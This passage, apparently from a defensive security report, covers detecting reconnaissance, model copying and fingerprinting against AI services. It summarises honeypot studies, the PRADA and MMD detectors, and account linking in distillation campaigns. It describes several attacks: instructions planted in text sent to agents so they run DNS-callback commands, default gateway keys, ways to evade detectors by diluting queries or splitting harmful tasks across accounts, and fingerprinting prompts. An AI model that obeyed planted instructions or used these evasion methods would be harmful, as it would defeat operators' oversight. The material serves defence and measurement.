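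The start of an encrypted connection is harder to fake. Web addresses that begin with https use an encryption protocol called TLS. Before encryption begins, the client sends a readable message, the Client Hello, that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Different programs send different lists. JA4, a method from the security company FoxIO, condenses the list into a short string, or fingerprint. One of Chrome's fingerprints is:

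`t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`

The first part is readable. The connection uses TCP (t), the ordinary transport protocol, and TLS version 1.3 (13). The client specified a domain (d), offered 15 encryption methods and 16 optional features, and requested HTTP/2 (h2). The second part is a hash, a short code computed from the sorted list of encryption methods. The third is a hash of the optional features and signature methods.

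FoxIO explains that sorting matters because Chrome has shuffled the order of its optional features since 2023, and some tools shuffle their encryption methods to avoid recognition. Dividing the fingerprint into separate parts also helps. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes a scanner that changed its single encryption method on each connection. Only the middle part of its fingerprint changed, so GreyNoise could track it by the first and last parts.

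A fingerprint identifies software, and often only the encryption library it uses. APNIC's examples include Sliver, a tool popular with intruders, and Addigy, a commercial product for managing Apple devices. Both use the Go programming language's encryption library and have identical JA4 fingerprints, so an alert on that fingerprint would fire for both. Fingerprints also go out of date. FoxIO expects an application's fingerprint to change about once a year as its library is updated.

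Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how well JA4 alone identifies the tool behind a website visit. They visited test websites with twelve tools, including simple download programs, scripted browsers and AI web-browsing agents, and recorded ordinary browsing from their own machines for comparison. They then trained a classifier to identify the tool, excluding the download programs. With JA4 alone, it was right 45% of the time. Adding network address data raised this to 81%, and adding details that a script on the page collects from the browser, such as screen size, raised it to 99%.

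JA4 did poorly mainly because agents that run on a user's own computer drive a normal browser and share its fingerprint. The 99% result is less useful for a model server, because a program that calls an endpoint directly has no browser and runs no page scripts, so the defender has only the weaker data.

JA4 is more useful on a chat page, where nearly all visitors use browsers and a Python program stands out, than on an endpoint built for programs, where most legitimate callers also look like Python. A mismatch between the User-Agent and the Client Hello is more useful than either trait alone. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) recommends comparing the two, because a request that names Chrome but opens the connection like another program is probably automated.

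GreyNoise published fingerprints from two methods related to JA4, JA4H for web requests and JA4T for the TCP connection underneath. It presumably used these because JA4 needs TLS, and Ollama serves unencrypted HTTP on its usual port. In a separate campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries, 99% of the attacks had the same JA4H fingerprint. GreyNoise concluded that the senders shared an automated tool, probably the free vulnerability scanner Nuclei.

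GreyNoise's public write-up gives only the beginning of that fingerprint, `po11nn060000`. According to the field guide in Arxignis' *JA4+ Fingerprinting*, this describes a POST request over HTTP/1.1 with no cookie, no referring page, six headers (lines of information about the request) and no preferred language. Many harmless programs send requests like that, so identifying the probe requires the hash that follows, which GreyNoise left out.

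The JA4T values have the same problem. GreyNoise lists fingerprints that start with 64240 as a sign of Ubuntu Linux running inside Windows, but FoxIO's own example for plain Windows 10 also starts with 64240. A firewall rule that blocks fingerprints starting with those five digits could shut out many ordinary customers.

### The order of visits

Probing software often works through the whole list of models, whereas a chat program typically reads the list once and its user stays with one model. One address sent "Hi" exactly 2,619 times to each of the eight models on one of Zenity Labs' decoys. Another address sent greetings to 31 models on a decoy gateway, in about 23,000 requests, while cycling through 40 keys that included `sk-1234`, a well-known default for LiteLLM.

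Some steps are suspicious enough to serve as signatures alone. A client that has just read the catalogue has little reason to request a model that isn't in it, though typing errors and outdated settings will cause some such requests. Elzer and colleagues recorded requests for models with names such as `zz_nonexistent_model_probe_qq`, probably sent to test how the server handles a request it should refuse. A default or placeholder key is another good signature if the owner has replaced the default.

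*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2026, describes intruders sending the prompt "Output only your specific model name with no additional text" to decoy LiteLLM gateways that still had the default key. In the same sessions, they extracted the gateway's master key from the running program's memory. Wiz thinks the answer to the prompt helped them decide whether to steal the key, use up the owner's paid quota or move on. The prompt alone would be a minor alert, but after a login with a default key it warrants an immediate look at the gateway.

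Wiz also found intruders planting instructions in text sent to agents, apparently telling them to run a command. The command caused a DNS lookup of a domain the intruder controlled, with a random string in the name to identify the session. The intruder could see from the lookup that the agent had obeyed, even if nothing appeared in its reply. Wiz had no copy of the prompts and inferred this from records of running programs. Defenders can check DNS logs for known callback domains, which exist to record such lookups. GreyNoise saw 580 of them, under only seven endings such as `oast.fun`. A model server has no ordinary reason to look one up, so apart from authorised testing, this signature should cause few false alarms.

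Signatures that match a sequence of requests miss visitors who leave before completing it. For *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a decoy at the University of Luxembourg that imitated 14 kinds of AI service, and 71% of the 2,342 addresses that contacted it sent a single request. In Elzer and colleagues' study, the median address sent two or three requests to a decoy. Only 1,072 of their 2,793 addresses requested the server's root page, the natural place to start. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some probers had already found the server in a search index, or used different addresses for different steps.

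### Catalogue reads and prompts

Zenity Labs counted roughly 60,000 liveness requests, mostly greetings, from 235 addresses. It also counted about 31,000 catalogue reads from about 1,000 addresses and 446 questions about the model's identity from 57 addresses. More than 1,400 addresses took part, so an alert on identity questions would have found about 4% of them, compared with around 70% for an alert on catalogue reads.

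In Zenity Labs' data greetings outnumbered catalogue reads, but three later studies recorded far more requests for information about the server than prompts:

| Study | Period in 2026 | Decoys imitated | Requests | Addresses | Requests for information about the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zenity Labs | February to June | Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe, OpenClaw | About 91,000 | Over 1,400 | 34%, counting catalogue reads only |
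| Hammouchi and Lenzini | May to July | 14 services | 24,192 | 2,342 | 64%, counting catalogue and root page only |
| Elzer and colleagues | June to September | Ollama | 290,887 | 2,793 | 79% |
| Lenhard | October to November | LiteLLM, vLLM, Ollama | 426,832 | 11,312 | 76.5% |

Zenity Labs' figure is low largely because two addresses sent greetings to every model, producing about 44,000 of the 60,000 liveness requests. Without them, catalogue reads would make up about two thirds of the total. GreyNoise's 88% also came from two addresses. Such totals mostly reflect whoever ran the program that sent the most requests that month, so counts of addresses better indicate how common a behaviour is, although one person can use many addresses.

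Measured by share of addresses, the studies differ on how common prompts are. Lenhard found that only about 6% of addresses asked a model to generate anything. In Elzer and colleagues' study, 36% of addresses called Ollama's main text-generation endpoint, slightly more than the share that called its main catalogue endpoint. Lenhard's decoys attracted many scanners looking for other things, such as exposed password files, which may explain part of the gap.

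Catalogue reads are still a better basis for a first alert, because one read reveals far more than "hi" does and the owner of a self-hosted server can spot it from the path in an ordinary access log. On a private server, any catalogue read without a valid key should trigger an alert. Chat programs read the catalogue all day on a gateway with many users, so the alert there has to cover only unknown addresses or failed keys.

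Most of the probing in these studies is crude, and a defender can recognise it with a short list of paths, prompts and default keys. This should be routine work, even for a small team.

### What honeypots cannot measure

Honeypots have no customers, so their records can't show how often a signature would flag innocent users. GreyNoise advises defenders to watch for the questions about US states and the letter r in "strawberry", but the second is a popular joke test of language models that ordinary users type for fun. Researchers send similar prompts too. Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server's answers to "hi" and to close variants of both questions so that their decoy would answer at a realistic speed. A signature loose enough to match small changes in wording would have flagged their tests.

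Operators have to measure a signature's false positive rate on real service traffic. Before turning on any alert, an operator can run the proposed signature over a few weeks of its own logs and count the matches from known customers. Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts if few requests are probes.

These decoys also mostly imitate self-hosted software that someone has left open, so they record little probing of a bank's chatbot or a large provider's paid service. Hammouchi and Lenzini did imitate several commercial interfaces that require a key, and prepared false keys to trace anyone who used them. Nobody used one in eight weeks, but this is weak evidence about key theft because the researchers had not planted the keys anywhere thieves would look.

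Careful probers are probably missing as well. Censys' *Ollama Drama* shows that its search index already labels some of the Ollama hosts it lists as honeypots, which makes those decoys easy to avoid. Other decoys can be recognised by their replies. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy has no model behind it, so it can't solve a fresh puzzle, and they acknowledge that it may answer in milliseconds where a real model needs seconds. Lenhard's visitors set such puzzles, for example asking the model to reverse a made-up code and change one of its digits. A prober who gets a wrong answer can leave after two requests, and the log will show only another brief visitor. The finding that most probing is crude therefore applies to probing that decoys record, and there is no good estimate of the rest.

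GreyNoise, Zenity Labs and Wiz all sell security products, and Lenhard's employer, Vectoral, sells fraud detection to AI providers. They gain when readers think the threat is large. This commercial interest doesn't seem to have distorted the counts, because the two university groups, which sell nothing, found much the same mix of requests. It matters more for how the traffic is interpreted. GreyNoise calls every session an "attack session", including those that consisted of "hi". Elzer and colleagues caution that traffic to an open server is not automatically malicious, and Hammouchi and Lenzini found that a substantial share of their addresses belonged to known scanning services. Wiz doesn't count requests or addresses, so its cases show what some intruders do but not how many do it.

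### Researchers or attackers

GreyNoise's conclusions about the two campaigns it observed are the opposite of what the requests alone would suggest. One campaign sent only harmless questions from two busy addresses, and GreyNoise attributes it to a "professional threat actor". The other used 62 addresses and tried to exploit a flaw by making servers connect to callback domains, and GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

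GreyNoise's main reason is that callbacks are a standard research technique for proving that a flaw exists without damaging anything. But it also says that the scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas suggest "grey-hat operations", meaning people who test without permission but perhaps without criminal aims. The timing is weak evidence, because researchers have free time at Christmas and intruders can expect staff to be away.

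The technique is weak evidence too, because intruders use the same services. Wiz saw callbacks in break-ins that ended with cryptocurrency mining on the victim's machine. In March and April 2026, Zenity Labs recorded a few dozen requests that tried to make Ollama decoys contact callback domains, and attributed them to "threat actors". Elzer and colleagues later recorded requests with the same address structure, including the word "rogue" in the same position, and classed them as attacks. The shared structure suggests a common template, so the trace may identify only the template, which anyone with a copy could use.

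The shared JA4H fingerprint doesn't show who was behind GreyNoise's 62 addresses either. One person renting servers in 27 countries would produce it, and so would dozens of people running the same free scanner. Hammouchi and Lenzini were more cautious about a similar case, in which three addresses sent nearly identical malicious code under the same unusual User-Agent. One address was on a Tunisian mobile network, and the other two were in Germany on the network of DigitalOcean, a cloud company. The researchers concluded that the senders shared a tool, but left open whether they were the same people.

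GreyNoise has better evidence for calling the two busy addresses hostile, since its sensors had already recorded both in attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws. But hosting companies rent the same address to successive customers, so some of that activity may have come from a different customer. Stevens thought the states question was meant to find open models to use, not necessarily to exploit, which is a more modest interpretation than GreyNoise's "exploitation pipeline".

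Retellings can easily blur these distinctions. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* took the Christmas timing as confirmation that the model-listing campaign was malicious, although GreyNoise's remark about the timing referred to the callbacks.

"Unknown" would have been a fairer label for the callback campaign. Whoever ran it, the owner of a real server would need to allow model downloads only from trusted sources and block outgoing connections that the server doesn't need. Even a researcher probing without permission has found a server that strangers can control.

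## Detecting reconnaissance from many queries taken together

A careful prober's questions may contain nothing that a signature could match. Suppose a visitor to the online shop asks which of two jackets is better in heavy rain, and then asks why. The visitor may be collecting the answers to work out which AI model the shop rents, but neither question reveals this. The defender can detect the probing only if the questions look odd as a group.

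A stateful detector uses a record of earlier requests to judge each new one, while a stateless detector judges each request alone. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a stateful classifier that judges the new request $x_t$ using the stored state $S_{t-1}$, then updates the state to $S_t$. The state can be as small as a count of each key's questions about the model, or as large as every question from the past week.

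The operator also has to choose which requests to judge together. A query window is a batch of requests judged as one, and it can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. This choice matters at least as much as the statistics.

### PRADA and the image models

Researchers first built stateful detectors for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes. Someone who wants to copy a classifier sends it thousands of pictures, records the class it returns for each and trains a substitute on the pairs. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed detecting this copying from the distances between the pictures one client sends.

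The distances between random pairs of points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A picture is also a point in a bounded space, since each pixel has a limited range of values, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's pictures to form a similar curve. Someone trying to copy the model with few real pictures makes more by altering the old ones by a chosen amount. Many distances are then nearly the same, which puts spikes in the curve.

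For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored picture in the same class. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a number between 0 and 1 that gets lower as the distances fit a bell curve less closely. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two copying methods after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. A third method began with about 5,000 random pictures, and PRADA detected it only after 5,560 queries. On a model that reads traffic signs, PRADA never detected one of the four methods at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold detected that method after 440 queries, but it also gave many false alarms when a harmless client sent a series of photographs of the same sign, as a camera in a moving car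 would. Juuti and colleagues also estimated that a copier who knew the threshold could avoid an alarm by sending three to ten extra queries for each useful one.

PRADA depends on the copier using artificial images, which later copying methods don't need. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works against the older methods but is insensitive to copying with natural images, because the distances between queries are then much like an honest client's.

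Some attacks on image classifiers change one picture slightly, over and over, until the model gets it wrong. According to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, defences from 2018 to 2022 flagged a user whose new image was too close to an earlier one. This suited image models because only attackers sent many similar pictures. Users of language models, however, often send similar requests for good reasons. A customer rewords a question that got a poor answer, and an accounting program sends the same instructions with a different invoice each time. A defence for language models therefore has to find groups of similar requests and judge whether each group is harmful. The paper concludes that grouping similar requests does not stop people who keep reworking a forbidden prompt.

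### Maximum mean discrepancy, step by step

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, measure only how far a window of queries, taken as a whole, differs from past harmless traffic, without trying to define what an attack looks like.

A small language model called a sentence encoder first turns each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "Where is my parcel?" would be close to "My order hasn't arrived" and far from a question about medieval history.

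The detector then compares the window with a reference batch of past harmless queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This needs a kernel, a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two vectors: 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For a reference batch $X$ of $m$ queries and a window $Y$ of $n$ queries, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

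The measure adds the average similarity between queries in the reference batch to the average similarity between queries in the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between queries in one group and queries in the other. If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the groups as within them, so the result is about zero. If the window holds a different kind of query, the similarity across the groups drops and the result rises.

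As a toy example, suppose the encoder gives each query one number, and the reference batch has two queries, at 0 and 1. Let the similarity between two queries be given by the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The similarity is then 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one, 0.14 at two, 0.01 at three and practically zero beyond that.

- **A harmless window, with queries at 1 and 2.** The similarity within each group is 0.61. The four similarities across the groups are 0.61, 0.14, 1 and 0.61, which average 0.59. The score is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.04.
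- **A hostile window, with queries at 4 and 5.** The similarity within each group is still 0.61, but the average across the groups is only 0.003. The score is 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.01 = 1.21.

The last step is to set the score threshold for raising an alarm. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those scores stay under. If that value were 0.3 in the toy example, the first window would pass and the second would raise an alarm. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of attacks, which is an advantage because few operators have any.

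In use, the detector compares each window with 20 reference batches and averages the scores. It also averages four versions of the kernel, which differ in how quickly similarity falls with distance.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of harmless windows, but the detector flagged only 0.3%. The averaging seems to explain this, because the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more by chance than an average of 20. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch per window, the detector flagged 5.3% of harmless windows, close to the expected 5%.

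### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published methods of copying a language model. One test paired machine-written medical questions, meant to draw out a model's medical knowledge, with medical questions from real users. Another paired text derived from Wikipedia with film reviews. Each window had 1,500 queries, and the share of attack queries ranged from 0% to 100%.

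The paper compares MMD with six earlier methods, adapted to work on the same vectors and windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of harmless traffic, allowing for how widely that traffic spreads. SEAT counts similar pairs of queries. DATE and pseudo-class energy score how unusual each query is, and CAP scores how much of the range of possible queries a client has covered. The table gives the false positive rate (the share of harmless windows flagged) and the true positive rate (the share of hostile windows flagged) for different shares of hostile queries.

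| Method | False positive rate | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | All hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
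| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows that were 5% hostile than MMD did, but it also flagged one harmless window in seven. Some of the difference comes from where each method's threshold is set. In a separate test on five pairings, moving MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection of windows that were 5% hostile from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from zero to 1.6%. MMD still looks better at that setting.

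The older detectors did much worse in their original forms. PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, about as good as random guessing. SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless users and 15.0% of attackers. One reason is that queries used to copy a model can be either more alike or more varied than ordinary traffic, and the older rules covered a change in only one direction. When Liu and colleagues set the adapted PRADA to flag a change in either direction, its average detection rate rose by 30 percentage points.

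MMD's detection rates vary widely between pairings of attack and normal queries, so the averages can mislead. When attack queries made up 5% of a window, MMD detected every window for a copying method that wraps each question in a fixed template. At the same share, it detected 4% of windows when the attack text came from Wikipedia and the normal queries were reading-comprehension questions, which also draw on Wikipedia. When attack queries made up 10%, it detected 51% and 61% of windows in the two pairings of this kind. These pairings most closely resemble a copier who sends plausible questions on the service's own subject, so they may predict real performance better than the average does.

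The harmless traffic was also easier to handle than a real service's would be. In 13 of the 14 pairings it came from a standard research dataset, such as news articles or film reviews. Liu and colleagues split each dataset at random, using four fifths as the reference and the rest for testing, so the test traffic did not differ systematically from the reference. A shop's traffic changes whenever there is a sale or a postal strike. They list such drift among the study's limitations and recommend recalculating the threshold regularly.

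The harmless windows were also drawn at random from a whole collection rather than from one person's queries. Real people repeat themselves, so a translator who uses a chatbot for legal contracts all week will produce a window quite unlike the service's average traffic, and MMD measures that difference. The 0.3% is therefore more believable for a window taken across a whole service than for a single account. To test a single account, the operator would need a reference built from other individual accounts.

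### Dilution and window size

Detection falls steeply as the hostile share shrinks, because the expected score scales with the square of that share. The score, MMD squared, is the squared distance between the averages of two batches, in a space that the kernel defines. If 5% of a window is hostile, the window's average moves 5% of the way towards the average of the hostile queries. The expected score is then 0.05 squared, or 1/400, of the score for a fully hostile window. At 10% hostile it is 1/100, and at 25% it is 1/16.

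The detector has to pick this signal out of chance variation between harmless batches, which shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the window. A rough guide to how visible an attack will be is therefore the hostile share squared, multiplied by the number of queries in the window:

| Window | Hostile share | Share squared × window size | Detected, on five pairings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
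| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

The detection rates are from Liu and colleagues' test of window sizes, and they rise as the guide rises. The five pairings used here were easier than the full set of 14, so the figure for 5% is 74.4% here and 59.0% for the full set. Windows that were at least half hostile almost always raised an alarm, even with only 100 queries.

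Bigger windows are better only if the hostile share of queries stays the same. If a prober sends 75 queries and then stops, they make up 5% of a window of 1,500, and the guide gives 3.75. In a window of 15,000 they make up only 0.5%, and the guide gives 0.375, so the extra harmless queries make the attack harder to find. Large windows also delay the alarm. A small service might need a week to collect 1,500 queries, and it will have answered all of them by then.

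Operators should therefore make windows purer before making them larger, by judging each account or key separately where possible. They can run a second detector across the whole service to find activity that spans several accounts. This needs the text of each query, which most default logs leave out. An operator who does not want to store prompts could compute the vector as each request arrives and keep only that, although the vector still carries much of the prompt's meaning and needs protection too.

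### Hostile queries in the reference

The detector relies on a reference made up of harmless traffic. A service that has been under slow attack for months may not have one. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference:

| Hostile share of reference | Harmless windows flagged | 5% hostile windows flagged | 10% hostile windows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
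| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5% of the reference hostile, the detector flagged most harmless windows and missed nearly all of those that were 5% hostile. This happened because the score depends on the size of the gap between the hostile shares of the window and the reference, regardless of which is larger. MMD can therefore show that two batches differ, but not which of them contains the attack. The detector flagged almost no windows when the shares were equal, about 60% when they differed by five percentage points, and 90% or more when they differed by ten.

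A sudden surge in alarms after an operator updates the reference may therefore mean that the new reference is contaminated, and the operator should check it before dismissing the alarms as noise. Light contamination is harder to notice. At 1% contamination, false alarms did not change, but detection of windows that were 5% hostile fell by half. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from traffic the operator trusts and controlling what enters the reference later. For the online shop, that could mean using conversations from customers who went on to buy something.

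They also found that copiers who adapted their queries to the detector lowered its detection rate but ended up with a worse copy.

### How few answers identify a model

All of these results concern model copying, which takes many queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that early methods needed millions, and that newer ones pick more informative queries and need fewer, which makes detection harder. Identifying which model a service runs takes even fewer queries.

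| Test | Requests to the target | Candidate models | Correct identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *LLMmap*, prepared questions | 3 | 42 | About 90% |
| *LLMmap*, prepared questions | 8 | 42 | 95.3% |
| *LLMmap*, ordinary prompts | Up to 30 | 42 | About 90% |
| *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* | 3 | 9 | 93.9% |
| *AdaptPrint*, one opening question | 2 | 27 | 56% to 66% |
| *AdaptPrint*, three opening questions | 6 | 27 | 80.6% |
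| LLMmap's questions in *AdaptPrint*'s test | 8 | 27 | 36.6% |

*LLMmap* tested its method on simulated applications whose system prompts and settings were not in its classifier's training data. Accuracy levelled off after eight questions. It was lower, at about 81%, for models that were left out of training and represented only by a fingerprint added afterwards, as is usual for a new model. The ordinary prompts were everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, picked at random from a public collection. Each gave less information, but enough of them together could also identify the model.

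*Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to choose three questions from a pool of 50. Three random questions from the same pool identified the model correctly 82.2% of the time, so careful selection helped less than one might expect. The test was easier than LLMmap's because it used nine small open models and did not vary the system prompts.

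*AdaptPrint* made the test harder by using 18 system prompts, ten of them written in the style of real services. LLMmap's questions then identified the right model only 36.6% of the time. AdaptPrint's method asks a question on the service's subject, then a second question based on the answer. It sends the same material to each candidate model and picks the one whose replies are most similar to the service's. In a trial on a public programming chatbot that openly names its model, two requests were enough to identify the model correctly.

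The gap between 95.3% and 36.6% for the same eight questions is a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure. *Reading Between the Lines* also warns that identifying a model from its answers alone is less reliable than using methods with access to its internals, because answers vary from one run to the next. Identification is even less reliable when a service sends different questions to different models. But a shortlist is often enough for a prober, and AdaptPrint's method had the right model among its top three 90.3% of the time.

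Detecting that a model has changed takes even less traffic. Some services return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that, with these, requests with one token of input and one of output were enough to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Log probabilities were available from 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through the gateway OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that also uses the first token of the answer. Neither method can be used to identify the model, and honest customers have good reason to use both.

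### Windows against a handful of probes

The rough guide from the copying tests can be used to estimate how well MMD would detect eight fingerprinting questions. In a window of 1,500 queries from the whole service, the eight questions make up 0.5% of queries and the guide gives 0.04, a sixth of the value in the case where the detector caught 1.2% of windows. In a window of 100, the guide gives 0.64, which falls between the values for the cases with detection rates of 1.2% and 4.8%, rates no better than chance alarms.

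This assumes that fingerprinting questions differ from normal traffic about as much as queries used to copy a model do. Some of LLMmap's questions are strange enough to stand out more, while AdaptPrint's are about the service's own subject and would presumably stand out less. PRADA would not help with either, because it does nothing until it has more than 100 distances.

Judging the prober's account alone removes the dilution but leaves only eight queries, and the smallest window Liu and colleagues tested had 100. With eight, the variety among honest customers becomes the main problem, because someone who asks eight questions about one jacket also looks nothing like the service's average traffic. A threshold loose enough to let that customer through would probably let the prober through too.

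For short probing, filters that judge single requests can do better than windows, at least against known tools. In AdaptPrint's tests, one common safety filter flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions and another flagged four. A filter for off-topic questions flagged 133 of 144 cases (the eight questions put to each of 18 services). It flagged only 3 of AdaptPrint's own 54 questions, so this advantage is unlikely to last.

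An operator can also make answers reveal less about the model. In *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, a second model reworded each answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy from at least 90% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model, and changed the meaning little. But rewording needs an extra model call for every answer, and the test covered only one fingerprinting tool. Most operators would do better to assume that a determined visitor can identify their model, and to make sure that knowing it gives little help in an attack.

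Window methods are more useful against reconnaissance that involves more requests. A simple count of requests per address will find the honeypot visitors who sent "Hi" thousands of times. A competitor might instead send several hundred questions across many subjects to find out whether a model is worth copying. That traffic probably resembles the start of a copying campaign, and if it comes from one account, the results for fully hostile windows of 100 suggest that MMD could flag it early. MMD would also flag a genuine customer evaluating the model before buying, so the provider should respond to an alarm by asking the account holder about the traffic rather than blocking the account.

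### Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

Other recent work on stateful detection covers harmful tasks that a user splits into parts. A model would refuse the whole task, but each part looks harmless, and the user combines the answers afterwards. This resembles reconnaissance, where each question is innocent on its own and only the combined answers are useful to an attacker.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a stateful defence as one that examines a user's stored queries and the model's responses, and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. Its test tasks are ones that weak models cannot do, that strong models with safety training refuse, and that a strong model without such training could answer. Someone who completes one of these tasks by asking for its parts separately must therefore have got help from the strong model.

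*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several existing monitors of this kind. One builds up evidence over a whole conversation. TurnGate looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability, so that the service can withhold it. TwinGate infers the aim of each request and retrieves earlier requests with the same aim from all of the service's traffic, without using account details. Sun and colleagues observe that monitors that follow a task from start to finish get their good results when they have the whole history from which the attacker combines answers.

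They then tested defences without that history. They built 91 tasks whose success a program can check, which together need 365 separate pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within those limits when the service could not tell which requests belonged together.

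Sun and colleagues also prove that the request log alone cannot solve part of this problem. Three accounts that each ask for one piece of a task might belong to strangers, or one person might control all three and combine the answers elsewhere. If the service receives the same requests in the same order either way, any program that works only from those records must make the same decisions. A better language model behind the monitor would not change this. The operator needs other evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, or has to make new accounts harder to obtain or control how people use the answers.

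When the requests do come from one account, tracking progress towards a goal could suit reconnaissance better than MMD. A service could keep a short record of which facts have been requested with each key, such as the model's name, the available tools and the system prompt. One such request is weak evidence, but a key used to request all three and nothing else is worth investigating. The record takes a few bytes and needs no stored prompts, and the service can raise an alarm at the third request, long before a statistical test has enough data. The method's false positive rate is unknown, and it would miss a prober who identifies the model from ordinary questions, such as ones about jackets.

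## Linking activity spread across accounts and providers

An operator that records which facts each key has asked for will miss someone who uses three keys and asks for one fact with each, because each key's record then shows only a single harmless question. Sun and colleagues proved that an operator cannot tell from the requests alone who controls the keys, so it has to look at other details, such as who pays for each account, where the connections come from and when they arrive. Account linking means using these details to work out which accounts one person or organisation controls.

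The best public evidence about account linking comes from distillation campaigns. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of using thousands of accounts to collect answers for training. The campaigns were aimed at copying rather than reconnaissance, but they are relevant because their operators, like careful probers, needed to get many answers from a service without any one account standing out.

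### How ordinary each account can look

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs generated over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, over a period Anthropic doesn't give. A programmer making heavy use of a coding agent could reach that number in a few days.

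Later disclosures include enough dates to work out daily averages. The first row below uses OpenAI's figures, as reported in Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The other rows use figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
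| Against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), extracting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

These are averages, and a few accounts may have sent most of the requests. The Zhipu figure also assumes that both of Anthropic's numbers refer to the same ten days. Even with these caveats, the averages differ widely. Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to stand out among people typing into a chat window, but not among companies running applications. The users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over two days. A per-account limit low enough to catch them would also catch nearly everyone else,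 and four queries give the window statistics described earlier almost no data.

### How defenders join accounts

Neither company has published its linking method in detail, but the general approach is familiar from payment fraud detection. A program links any two accounts that share a trait that suggests a common owner, such as a payment card. Accounts linked directly or through other accounts form a group, and the defender examines the group's traffic as if one customer had sent it. Four thousand accounts with four prompts each are then treated as one customer with 16,000 prompts of the same kind, which is much easier to notice.

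Each trait also has innocent explanations:

| Shared trait | Why it may point to one controller | Who else shares it |
| --- | --- | --- |
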